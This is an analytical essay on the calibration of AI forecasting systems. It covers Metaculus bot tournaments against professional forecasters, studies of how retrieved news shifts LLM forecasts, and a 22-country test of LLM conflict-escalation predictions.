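The clearest early evidence of upward bias comes from the first tournament, which had 55 bots. *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024) compared a team of nine bots with the Pros on 113 questions. The bots scored −11.3 on average (95% confidence interval −21.8 to −0.7). A forecaster would score about the same by randomly giving either 28% or 72% to events whose true probability is 50%.

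Events that the bot team gave a 29% chance happened 12% of the time. The Pros' forecasts were closer to the actual frequencies. The lowest fifth of their forecasts centred on 2%, and none of those events happened. The highest fifth centred on 83%, and 72% of those events happened.

If the 113 questions were split into five equal groups of about 23, the bots' 12% figure represents only about three events. With a true rate of 29%, a group of that size would contain three or fewer events about 7% of the time by chance. But the bots' results did not depend on one group, because their calibration curve as a whole lay noticeably below the line of perfect calibration. Liptay concluded that the bots tended to predict that things would happen more often than they did.

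The team also gave far fewer forecasts below 20% than the Pros did. That would be reasonable for a forecaster who knows little, since the best guess on an unfamiliar question is the share of all questions that resolve "yes", about 30% on Metaculus. The bots did know less than the Pros. On average, they gave events that happened a probability 21 points higher than events that didn't, compared with 36 points for the Pros. But knowing less doesn't explain the miscalibration, because when a calibrated forecaster gives events a 29% chance, 29% of them happen, however little the forecaster knows.

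On the five questions where the bots did worst relative to the Pros, the bots gave probabilities between 70% and 75%, while the Pros gave much lower ones. All five resolved "no". The bots' five best results came from questions where the Pros were confidently wrong, with forecasts above 89% or below 11%. Most of the bots' other scores were mildly negative. A forecaster who overstates unlikely events would produce this kind of record, with many small losses and an occasional large gain when something unlikely happens.

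### Upward bias or compression?

On the log-odds scale, 29% is 1.10 above 12%. An upward bias of that size would add 1.10 to the log-odds on every question. Compression that turned 12% into 29% would instead multiply every log-odds value by 0.45. The two faults would therefore affect the bots' higher forecasts differently.

| Bot team's forecast | Share that happens, if upward bias | Share that happens, if compression |
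|---|---|---|
| 29% | 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 72% | 46% | 89% |

If the bots had only compressed their forecasts toward 50%, events they put at 72% would nearly always have happened, and the upper part of the calibration curve would have been above the line. It was below the line, so upward bias is the better explanation. The five worst questions also fit upward bias, but they are weak evidence because Liptay chose them for their bad scores. The bots' forecasts stayed closer to 50% than the Pros' did, which suggests some compression as well.

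Another of Liptay's tests can be scored without knowing the outcomes. Metaculus asked whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies would be above $1.5 trillion on a certain date, whether it would be above $2 trillion, and whether it would fall between the two. The probabilities of the value being between the two and being above $2 trillion must add up to the probability of it being above $1.5 trillion. On questions of this kind, the probabilities of the two parts summed to 1.02 times the probability of the whole for the Pros and 1.24 times for the bot team. Most individual bots did considerably worse than the bot team.

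This resembles the surplus that Zhu and Griffiths found, and either general fault can produce it. For example, an event with a true probability of 50% might consist of two parts with probabilities of 20% and 30%. Compression by a factor of 0.72 leaves the whole at 50% but raises the parts to 27% and 35%, which add up to 1.24 times the whole. An upward bias of 0.85 raises the whole to 70% and the parts to 37% and 50%, which gives the same ratio. A salience effect is an unlikely cause, because a cryptocurrency total between two thresholds is no more vivid than one above the lower threshold.

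None of these results show whether models overstate dramatic events more than dull ones. The questions covered many subjects, and Liptay did not compare dramatic events with equally rare dull ones. If the bots exaggerated the chance of wars, they may have exaggerated the chance of a high cryptocurrency price just as much.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave a larger set of 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without news retrieval. Their forecasts averaged 11.8, 7.1 and 14.0 percentage points above the share of events that happened. Upward bias and compression toward 50% differ most in forecasts near 50%. When a model gave about 50%, the event typically happened less than half the time, which compression cannot explain.

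These questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025, so the models may have known some of the answers. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probable leaks, because all three models were nearly certain and correct. Leaks should make forecasts more accurate, so the true bias may be larger than measured. The models showed an upward bias without retrieval, so alarming news articles are not necessary to produce one.

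Since all three models erred in the same direction, a median across them would keep most of the error. Spiro goes further and describes the three as a single oracle with noise, because their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure overstates their similarity because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models' errors on a question include the same outcome. If two forecasters varied independently around 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, on events that happen 30% of the time, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.84.

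### Why "no" outcomes punish a lean toward "yes"

Most forecasting questions ask whether something will change by a deadline, and usually it does not. In the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the bot tournament resolved "no", according to Metaculus. In spring 2026 the share was 67%, close to the 70% or so on the main Metaculus site.

Suppose one forecaster gives 50% to every question and another gives 60%. The second forecaster gains 18 points on each question that resolves "yes" and loses 22 on each that resolves "no". If half the questions resolve "no", the second forecaster loses an average of 2 points per question. With the same lean toward "yes", the average loss is 9 points if 67% of questions resolve "no" and 14 if 80% do.

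A bot's score can therefore improve from one season to the next just because more events happened. A bot can also look well calibrated on average in a season with unusually many "yes" outcomes. Rewording half of the questions to swap "yes" and "no" would cancel much of this effect.

One bot maker regarded positive bias as "a major issue" and tried a crude remedy in the second quarter of 2025. The bot skipped every yes-or-no question to which the model gave a probability above 50%. The bot maker later judged this a mistake, because rival bots earned points by answering those questions correctly. The remedy also leaves low forecasts uncorrected. If the model gives 6% to an event with a 2% chance of happening, the bot still submits 6%.

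### Six seasons against the Pros

The first two tournaments had only yes-or-no questions. From 2025 the bots also had to answer multiple-choice questions and forecast quantities, so the table gives a separate score for yes-or-no questions where Metaculus has published one.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Yes-or-no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | −11.3 |
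| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | −9.8 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | −14.8 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | −2.51 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero | – |

The fall in early 2025 probably does not mean that bots got worse at judging whether an event will happen. Wilson and Bash, of Metaculus, reported a score of −37.5 on the new multiple-choice questions in the first quarter, which pulled down the average. The Pros may also have improved as they got used to working together. An in-house bot running GPT-4o is a rough baseline because its prompt hardly changed. It finished 4th of 55 in the first tournament and 82nd of 96 in the fourth, which suggests that the other bots were improving.

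The large change came between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. Newer models explain some of it. The ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later model in that series for at least part of their final forecast. Bot makers had also improved the steps around the model. Until mid-2025, a simple in-house bot with one search and one prompt could finish first or second, but in spring 2026 the best such bot came 18th of 173.

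By summer 2026, the Pros' lead over the bots had shrunk to 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance alone could easily produce (p = 0.935), according to Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten when Wilson ranked people and bots together.

A team of the ten best bots nearly matched the Pros, but bots in general did not. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the best nine bots had been two years earlier. A forecast from an ordinary system is therefore unlikely to be as accurate as the ten-bot team's.

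### Rare events under an equal score

An overall tie is very weak evidence about the bots' accuracy on small probabilities. If an event has a true probability of 2% and the Pros give it 2%, a bot team that gives it 4% loses 0.6 points on average. The confidence interval for spring 2026 extended 3.6 points in each direction. Even if all 99 shared questions that season had been about such events and the bots had doubled every probability, their expected loss would have been well within that margin.

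Larger exaggerations can also go unnoticed in the average score. A bot team that gives 10% to events with a true probability of 2% loses about 5 points on each. If those events made up a fifth of the questions, the team would lose one point per question overall, and could make up for that with slightly better forecasts on the rest. In spring 2026 the bots beat the Pros by 3.47 points on questions about quantities and lost to them by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions. The samples were small, but questions about rare events are yes-or-no questions, the type on which the bots were still behind.

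The Pros scored better on 64% of the questions that season, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Overstating unlikely events would produce this pattern, as it would have in 2024. Several other things would also produce it, such as occasional overconfidence among the Pros, so the pattern alone does not show that the bots overstated unlikely events.

Calibration results are a more direct check, but those from after the first tournament are few and mixed. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the bot team was a single bot, pgodzinai, whose forecasts matched the outcomes well. Its maker had told the model that only 35% of Metaculus questions resolve "yes". The lowest fifth of its forecasts still averaged 7%, against 2% for the Pros. So even in 2024, not every bot had an upward bias, though one carefully built bot is little evidence about the rest.

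Miscalibration was still common in the first half of 2025. According to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a statistical correction improved the Brier score of the bots' yes-or-no forecasts from those two seasons by 0.016. If the correction removed all of the miscalibration, the forecasts had typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 13 percentage points (the square root of 0.016 is 0.126). Forecasts that were too extreme could have gained as much from correction as forecasts that were too high, so the improvement does not establish the direction of the error.

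The evidence for 2026 is thinner still, because the main analysis of the spring tournament compares the teams by type of question and discusses neither calibration nor differences between topics. The six seasons together have roughly 600 shared questions, about 100 each. Detecting a doubling of a 2% risk would take about 630, even if every question were about such a risk. The forecasts of all the bots on all the questions would make a better sample than the team comparison, but they would still have to include enough rare events.

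Results by topic would not isolate the salience effect either, unless the topics were much narrower than usual. Spiro sorted questions into five broad categories, including geopolitics, and compared the models' average error in each with that of the Metaculus community. For questions that resolved before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that the models inherited human biases from their training text. With only five categories, that correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.053), and it was −0.28 for the 60 questions that resolved later. A category such as geopolitics can also include questions about both the outbreak of a war and the date of a routine summit, so a high average error there would not show which of the two the models overstated.

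Rounding and built-in limits can also push up the bots' lowest forecasts. One participant in 2025 reported that models asked for forecasts to the nearest 1% mostly gave them in steps of 5 or 10 points. Many bot makers also set a floor and a ceiling for their forecasts. In a survey of the fall 2025 tournament, 38% of the prize winners said they did this, and those who did tended to score higher.

Under the scoring rule, a floor on forecasts can improve a bot's score. If the floor raises a forecast from 0.5% to 3%, the bot scores 2.5 points lower than it would have without the floor when the event does not happen, and 179 points higher when it does, perhaps because the bot had misread the question. The floor therefore raises the average score if more than about 1.4% of such events happen. Overstating the rarest events is good tournament strategy for a bot that makes occasional gross mistakes,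 but a reader who takes the 3% as an estimate of risk will be misled.

### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest. De Neufville, who works with the company Preseen, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that one of its systems came third in the spring 2026 cup. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. AI systems took first and second place in the final standings, the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). De Neufville compares these results to exhibition matches because the cups are not strict head-to-head tests.

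Evidence from *ForecastBench* supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems.

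Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their predictions. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A model that copies prices will be about as well calibrated as the market, but that doesn't show how well it would forecast a rare event with no market, such as a coup.

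Copying market prices would also copy any overreaction by traders. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures markets swung sharply toward the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. A system that followed the futures market would have made the same mistake as the traders. This is a single case, though, and Good Judgment, which chose it, has an interest in the outcome.

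## What reading the news does to a forecast

The models that Spiro tested leaned toward "yes" without reading any news, so an upward bias can occur without articles, though articles could add to it. Hardly anyone reports that a government is secure, so a search for news about a possible coup returns articles that discuss the coup. The same reporting bias skews training text. If such articles affect a model as vivid examples affect people, they should raise its forecast even when they contain no real evidence that a coup is coming.

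A researcher can test this by asking the same model the same questions with and without articles and comparing the average forecasts. Lu and Zhang made this comparison in *The Corroboration Illusion*, which is about the effect of fabricated news on forecasts but also reports how the forecasters did with genuine articles.

### The same questions with and without articles

Lu and Zhang used 500 resolved questions from *ForecastBench*, most of them originally from the prediction market Polymarket. Only 15% of the events happened. Their system searched 17.4 million English news articles, using only those a web crawler had saved in the 60 days before the forecast date so that no article could give away the outcome. It took the 20 closest matches, had a language model rate their relevance from 1 to 6, and kept up to ten rated 4 or higher. The forecaster read summaries of these and made five forecasts,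 and the system used the median. The forecasters were two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters) and Hermes-3 (8 billion).

| Forecaster | Mean forecast | Brier score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no articles | 33% | 0.159 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, with articles | 49% | 0.250 | 0.72 |
| Hermes, no articles | 42% | 0.192 | 0.72 |
| Hermes, with articles | 48% | 0.226 | 0.75 |
| Always 15% | 15% | 0.127 | 0.50 |

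(The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. Guessing gives 0.50.)

Both models' forecasts were far too high before the models read any articles, and the articles raised them further. With articles, Qwen scored no better than someone who answers 50% every time. Both models did get slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, so the articles contained some information.

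The size of that effect follows from the averages. A Brier score is the squared gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, plus the variance of the errors. Qwen's squared gap rose from 0.18² = 0.032 to 0.34² = 0.116. This increase of 0.083 accounts for nearly all of the 0.091 by which Qwen's score worsened. For Hermes, the increase in the squared gap accounts for all of the worsening.

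Since 85% of these events did not happen, the higher average could still come from either upward bias or compression.

### Do the articles cause the rise?

Forecasts also rose with the number of articles, from an average of 20% on questions for which no article passed the relevance filter to 46% on questions with three to five. The articles may not have caused this rise, because events that get more coverage may really be more likely. For example, reporters write more about a merger when the companies are already negotiating. Qwen averaged 33% across all 500 questions when it had no articles, so the 20% probably reflects the kind of question that gets no coverage as well as the lack of articles.

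To test whether reading articles changes forecasts, Lu and Zhang added articles while keeping the questions fixed. A language model wrote five articles for each question, with instructions to weigh developments pointing toward "yes" and "no" equally. The average forecast rose by 3 points for Hermes, 4 for Qwen and 7 for a Qwen forecaster with a more cautious prompt. These increases are unlikely to be due to chance. Two runs of Qwen with identical articles differed by 6 points on a typical question, but over 500 questions such differences should mostly cancel, changing the average by only about 0.3 points. The forecasters already had real articles, so the increases measure the effect of reading more articles, not of reading a first one.

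Adding articles raised Qwen's average from 49% to about 53%. Compression pulls an average toward 50% but would not normally carry it past that point, which suggests the articles also caused at least some upward shift. The forecaster with the lowest starting average rose the most, as compression would predict, so both faults were probably present.

The models may have been right to react. The one balanced article that Lu and Zhang print is about the possible insolvency of Tether, a cryptocurrency company. Its headline mentions concerns about financial stability, and the text describes subpoenas and a shortfall of nearly $1 billion in reserves. Anyone who believed the article would think insolvency more likely than before.

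A balanced article can raise a forecast for an unlikely event. If something has a 5% chance of happening, most developments should point toward "no". A reader who finds that half of them point toward "yes" has good reason to go above 5%, provided the article is a fair sample of the facts. Journalists who give both sides equal space regardless of the evidence could therefore mislead a forecaster. The rise in the forecast may come less from vivid details than from a sensible response to a skewed sample, which a warning about vivid examples would not correct.

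Lu and Zhang also tried making one forecast per article, plus one with no article, and taking the median. This improved Qwen's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. They attribute the gain to removing the effect of reading many articles together, although a median of more forecasts is also less noisy. The gain made up for less than a third of the accuracy Qwen had lost by reading the articles.

None of these tests compares dramatic events with dull ones. A few of the printed examples suggest that Qwen exaggerated the chances of more than just disasters, but they are weak evidence because Lu and Zhang chose them for another purpose. When it read only genuine articles, Qwen gave a 25% chance to Nice winning the French football league (market 1%), 25% to a particular player winning a poker championship (market about zero), 15% to Tether becoming insolvent (market 9%) and 15% to China lifting its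 ban on Bitcoin (market 1%).

### A forecaster told to weigh base rates

The forecaster with the cautious prompt was the most accurate of those that read articles. Lu and Zhang asked it to weigh base rates and distrust single-source reports. They also told it that most questions of this kind resolve "no", that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen, and that only concrete, confirmed developments justify moving far from the base rate. Its forecasts averaged 39%, with a Brier score of 0.184 and a ranking score of 0.74.

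Lu and Zhang changed the prompt and the article filter together and did not test either change alone, so we don't know how much of this improvement came from the prompt. The new filter kept at most five articles, each with a relevance rating of at least 5, so the forecaster also read less. A comparison of 38 prompts, covered later with other corrections, is better evidence about the effect of wording.

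The result is also modest, since the cautious forecaster still averaged 24 points too high and scored worse than plain Qwen did with no articles. Part of its advantage may come from the remark that most questions resolve "no", which was true of this set. The same remark would push forecasts the wrong way on questions that mostly resolve "yes".

### How articles mislead larger models

The effect of news on larger models varies. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 150 questions from early and mid-2025. The models answered each question once without news and once with up to ten news snippets published before the question was created. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers, averaged over the four models.

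| Field | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Each figure comes from 25 questions and four models, so the drop in geopolitics amounts to five answers out of 100. The published Brier scores are an unreliable measure of the size of the errors. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but has a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities matched its answers, the worst possible score would be 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. Some of the confidence figures may refer to the chosen answer and not to "yes".

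Karkar and Chopra's individual cases show whether the news pushed forecasts up or down, which accuracy does not. One question asked whether the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news, the model gave this a 34% chance. After reading about the index's recent rise and analysts' optimistic targets, it gave 54%. The index stayed below 6,050. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias.

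Their example of giving too much weight to rumour is a question about whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. In the printed reasoning, the model raised its probability from 12% to 42% after reading the news. The tariffs did not exceed 150%. But the news also reported that they had already reached as much as 145%, which the model did not seem to know when it answered without articles. That information made a large increase reasonable, and a single "no" outcome does not show that 42% was too high.

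Irrelevant news can also wrongly lower a forecast. The model was asked whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, it assumed MATS was an academic programme and gave 58%. With news, the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the forecast fell to 35%. Applications opened in March. This error is unrelated to drama or to a bias toward "yes".

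*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested agents built on eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents, which decide for themselves what to search for and read, answered 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. They used archived news and web pages that another model had screened for later information. Research improved the overall score of all eight. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score, for example, fell from 0.209 to 0.173.

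Wang and colleagues then looked for questions on which the models, on average, did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. With research, the models no longer did worse on 41 of these questions, but they began to do worse on 11 others. On another 76, they did worse with or without research. On one of the 41 improved questions, models without tools gave a 60% to 83% chance that South Korea's central bank would hold its interest rate, as it had done for a long time. After reading about a split vote and rising inflation, they all lowered that chance to 30% or less, and the bank did raise the rate.

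The clearest overestimate was for an uncrewed test flight of India's Gaganyaan spacecraft, which did not launch by the mid-September deadline. With only the news archive, no model put the chance of a launch by then above 40%. With only web search, four models put it between 50% and 75%. Two of them relied on a possible launch window that had circulated on social media, although the head of the programme had more recently pointed to the end of 2026 or later. Wang and colleagues conclude that models give more weight to how specific a report is than to who issued it and when.

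Other errors had different causes. All the models predicted that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend, because nearly every published forecast did, but it earned $43.1 million. Research also lowered every model's estimated probability that the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by mid-September. Their research covered the long production time of a gold coin but missed a $1 coin that was on a faster schedule. The Mint released the $1 coin, so the models had understated the probability of an unusual event.

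News helped little or not at all in politics and geopolitics, which include most of the coups and wars, though the samples are small. Forecasts on geopolitics became less accurate on average in both of these studies, but the more recent one had only 15 geopolitics questions. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. Web search improved every model's overall score but hurt seven of the ten on the 30 political questions. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on the political questions without search, but its Brier score was 48% worse than the market's when it used search. Wang and colleagues suggest that coverage of geopolitics is largely commentary and competing predictions. These scores do not measure whether the political forecasts were too high.

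### News from a war

One study, *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026), does measure the direction of the error on dramatic events. It used 65 Polymarket questions about the war in Ukraine, such as whether Russia would capture a certain city by a certain date. Only three resolved "yes". Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini first forecast each market's price a week ahead from the current price and a short overview, then forecast it again with English-language news, a price chart, a war map and comments from traders.

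The forecasts averaged 2.0 points above the later market price with only the basic information and 3.4 points above it with the additional material. The prices were themselves 3.5 points above the actual frequency of captures, so the models probably overstated the chance of capture by more than these gaps. The extra 1.4 points is small in absolute terms, but not for events that happened in fewer than 5% of cases.

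Khandoga and colleagues also found that when the material raised a forecast, the change was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. But even random increases would be wrong more than half the time, because most of these cities did not fall and prices would tend to sink as deadlines approached. The material also combined news with other information, so these figures don't isolate the effect of news. News alone increased the forecast errors of all three models, but the study was too small to establish that firmly.

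The material did not harm forecasts in this way on 46 diplomatic questions about the same war. Since battles are more vivid than negotiations, this contrast is about the closest the retrieval studies come to showing a salience effect. But the two sets of questions were not matched, so the contrast can't isolate one. They may have had different base rates, and English-language reporters may know more about negotiations than about the front line. Adding Ukrainian military sources lowered the average exaggeration from 3.4 to 3.2 points, which suggests that the choice of articles matters a little.

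### How far the small-model result carries over

The 16-point jump in Qwen's average probably does not carry over to current systems. Lu and Zhang copied their sequence of steps from *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used the much larger GPT-4. In that paper, articles improved the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.186. The complete system rarely gave low probabilities, but its remaining errors looked more like compression toward the middle than upward bias. Events with forecasts near zero happened less often than predicted, and events with forecasts near 100% happened more often.

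Qwen2.5-7B is also a weak forecaster without news. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave it and several other models Polymarket questions without any news. On about 1,500 recent questions, it scored 0.234, worse than the 0.216 from always giving the share of events that happened as the forecast. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A model that cannot beat a constant forecast without news may also be poor at judging how much weight an article deserves.

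The quality of the search matters too. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, compared several kinds of search on *ForecastBench* questions. A fixed set of three queries to the weaker of two search services improved the Brier score only from 0.123 to 0.122. When the model directed its own searches on the better service, the score improved to 0.114. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date, which would make search look somewhat more useful than it is.

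These improvements do not rule out the possibility that reading the news raised the forecasts, because a Brier score also depends on how many of the events happened. In the 2026 test by Wang and colleagues, 62% of the questions resolved "yes". There, the same rise in the average forecast from 33% to 49% that worsened Qwen's score would have improved it by about 0.067. The study does not report average forecasts, so its main result is weak evidence of whether reading made the agents lean toward "yes".

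An earlier question set from the same researchers is a better check. Three models answered its 300 Polymarket questions, 22% of which resolved "yes", with and without the news archive. The archive improved their Brier scores by 0.004 to 0.018. For a forecaster whose average forecast was right to begin with, a rise of 16 points would by itself have worsened the score by 0.026, so the articles would have had to supply a lot of useful information to produce a net improvement. Lee and colleagues found an improvement across all ten models on questions that resolved "yes" 27% of the time, which is also evidence against a rise that large.

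Smaller shifts are much harder to rule out. In the Ukraine study, the added material moved Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.4 points and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash by only 0.5, so a more capable model is not necessarily less affected by what it reads. If every forecast rose by 3 points, the Brier score of a forecaster with the right average would increase by only about 0.001, which is too little for any of these tests to detect. The same rise would turn a correct forecast of 2% into one of 5%.

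## Forecasting escalation in 22 countries

The Ukraine study covered a single, heavily reported war. If heavy reporting makes violence seem more likely, models should overstate its likelihood more in countries that are often in the news than in those that rarely are. Poli Nemkova made this comparison across 22 countries in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*. The models were given no news in the main test, so differences between countries must come from what they learned in training.

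### How often the models said yes

Nemkova tested two models, Meta's open Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each was given the name of a country and a 30-day period, and answered yes or no to whether deaths in armed conflict would exceed 130% of their recent level. The outcomes come from ACLED, a project that records political violence and protests around the world. The test set has 660 cases, 30 for each country, and deaths exceeded the threshold in 132 of them, or 20%.

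To measure coverage, Nemkova divided the number of English-language news articles about each country by the number of conflict events there. The ratio varies 224-fold, from 0.29 articles per event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Seven countries have at most two articles per event, eleven have between two and ten, and four (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland) have more than ten.

The published results give each model's precision, which is the share of its yes answers that were right, and its recall, which is the share of escalations for which it said yes. Together they show how often the model said yes:

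yes answers = recall × escalations / precision

For GPT-4o in the least covered countries, this is 0.604 × 53 / 0.221 = 145 of 210 cases, or 69%.

| | Up to 2 articles per event | 2 to 10 | More than 10 | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths rose past the threshold | 25% | 22% | 4% | 20% |
| Llama said yes | 100% | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| GPT-4o said yes | 69% | 39% | 0% | 41% |

Llama predicted escalation more than three times as often as it happened, and GPT-4o about twice as often. In the countries with the most coverage, though, GPT-4o predicted no escalations and missed all five that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

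### Coverage or reputation

These results partly support the availability account, because both models predicted violence too often. But the simplest form of the account implies that more reporting leads to higher forecasts, whereas both models overpredicted most, in percentage points, where there were fewest articles per event.

Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into types instead of forecasting, and the results for individual countries support this. Llama gave the same answer in all 30 cases for 18 of the 22 countries, and GPT-4o did so for 14. The table shows seven countries, with 30 cases each.

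| Country | Articles per event | Escalations | Llama said yes | GPT-4o said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 0.29 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| South Sudan | 1.02 | 9 | 30 | 24 |
| Ukraine | 4.21 | 3 | 30 | 14 |
| Lebanon | 6.51 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Iran | 12.12 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Belarus | 15.34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel | 63.9 | 1 | 30 | 0 |

A country's reputation for violence would explain most of Llama's answers. Israel, the most covered country, accounts for 30 of Llama's 35 yes answers in the top group, so thin coverage can't be why Llama answers yes. Reputation explains GPT-4o's answers less well, because GPT-4o never answered yes for Syria or Ethiopia, which have both had devastating civil wars.

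Reputation is also a poor guide to this question, which is about a rise in deaths, not their level. If deaths occurred independently at a constant rate, a country averaging 10 deaths per period would exceed 13 in about 14% of periods, while one averaging 100 would exceed 130 in less than 1%. Deaths in real wars cluster, so large jumps are more common than this, but deaths can still be less likely to rise by 30% in a long, intense war than in a minor one. Deaths rose past the threshold more often in Lebanon than in Myanmar, yet both models always predicted that they would in Myanmar and would not in Lebanon.

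The availability account could still hold in a different version, in which the share of stories about violence matters more than their number. The coverage ratio measures how much journalists write per event, but not what they write about. Ukraine has the most articles of any country in the study, 1.1 million, but is in the middle group because it also has the most conflict events. A model may have read little about Somalia, nearly all of it about violence, and a great deal about Poland, hardly any of it about violence. Under this version, availability would produce the same pattern as reputation, so the two explanations would be hard to tell apart.

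The comparison between groups also relies on few countries. Two of the four most covered countries, Belarus and Poland, were at peace, so the low number of yes answers there may be unrelated to coverage.

### Recent trends without a country name

Nemkova also trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the earlier months of the data. It used eleven features describing the weeks before each forecast. Eight were numbers, including total deaths, the deaths in the worst single event and the ratio of deaths in the last 14 days to deaths in the 14 days before. The other three indicated whether the trend was rising, falling or stable. None of the features identified the country.

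Nemkova's main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. It equals twice the number of correct yes answers divided by the sum of all yes answers and all escalations. The table adds two measures calculated from the published figures. The last two rows come from a second test, in which the models also saw how many conflict events ACLED had recorded in each of three earlier months.

| Forecaster | F1 | All answers correct | Yes answers correct |
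|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 0 | 80% | – |
| Always yes | 0.333 | 20% | 20% |
| Llama, country name only | 0.374 | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, country name only | 0.333 | 59% | 25% |
| Logistic regression | 0.402 | 65% | 30% |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.252 | 62% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.168 | 64% | 16% |

The regression had the best F1, but it predicted escalation in 39% of cases, almost as often as GPT-4o. Nemkova had weighted its training so that the escalations together counted as much as the far more numerous quiet months. F1 gives no credit for correctly predicting quiet months, so it favours forecasters that predict escalation often. The regression's real advantage was that it better distinguished the months with escalation from the quiet ones.

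Recent trends are useful even when used very crudely. One rule predicted escalation whenever deaths in the last two weeks were more than 1.3 times those in the previous two, and 29% of those predictions were right. Specialised conflict models rely heavily on the same kind of information. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports that the baseline for ViEWS, an early-warning system that combines many statistical models, scored 0.63 at ranking places by risk. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Adding the history of past conflict raised the score to 0.89, and the full system reached 0.95.

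Event counts made both language models predict escalation less often. Llama's yes answers fell from 69% of cases to 30%, and GPT-4o's from 41% to 23%, close to the true rate of 20%. The share of correct answers rose for both models, but their F1 fell, which Nemkova takes as evidence that they cannot interpret such data. The counts removed most of the overprediction but did not help the models identify which months were dangerous, as their yes answers were right about as often as random picks would have been. That is some progress for a reader worried about exaggerated risks, but not for an aid agency that needs early warnings.

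The regression also had better data than the language models. It used deaths up to the start of the forecast period, while the models received only event counts from earlier months. Nemkova acknowledges that the language models might do better with death counts.

### What a yes answer means

A yes answer doesn't show what probability the model assigned. If the models answer yes whenever they put the chance of escalation above 50%, compression cannot explain why Llama always answered yes for the least covered countries. Compression moves a 25% estimate toward 50% but never past it, so a forecaster with no other fault would still answer no. Llama's answers would have to come from upward bias, a salience effect or mistaken beliefs about these countries.

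But the models may have used yes to warn of serious risk, which can be sensible even when the probability is well below 50%. To maximize F1, a forecaster should say yes whenever the probability exceeds half the best F1 it can achieve. If that F1 is about 0.4, the threshold would be 20%, and by this standard it is reasonable to say yes every month to a 25% risk.

The same ambiguity affects GPT-4o's misses. A calibrated forecaster who gave a 4% chance of escalation in each of the 120 cases from the most covered countries would also say no every time and miss all five escalations, so these misses are not evidence that GPT-4o's probabilities were too low. The reversed order of Myanmar and Lebanon is better evidence of error because it does not depend on how high a probability must be for a model to answer yes.

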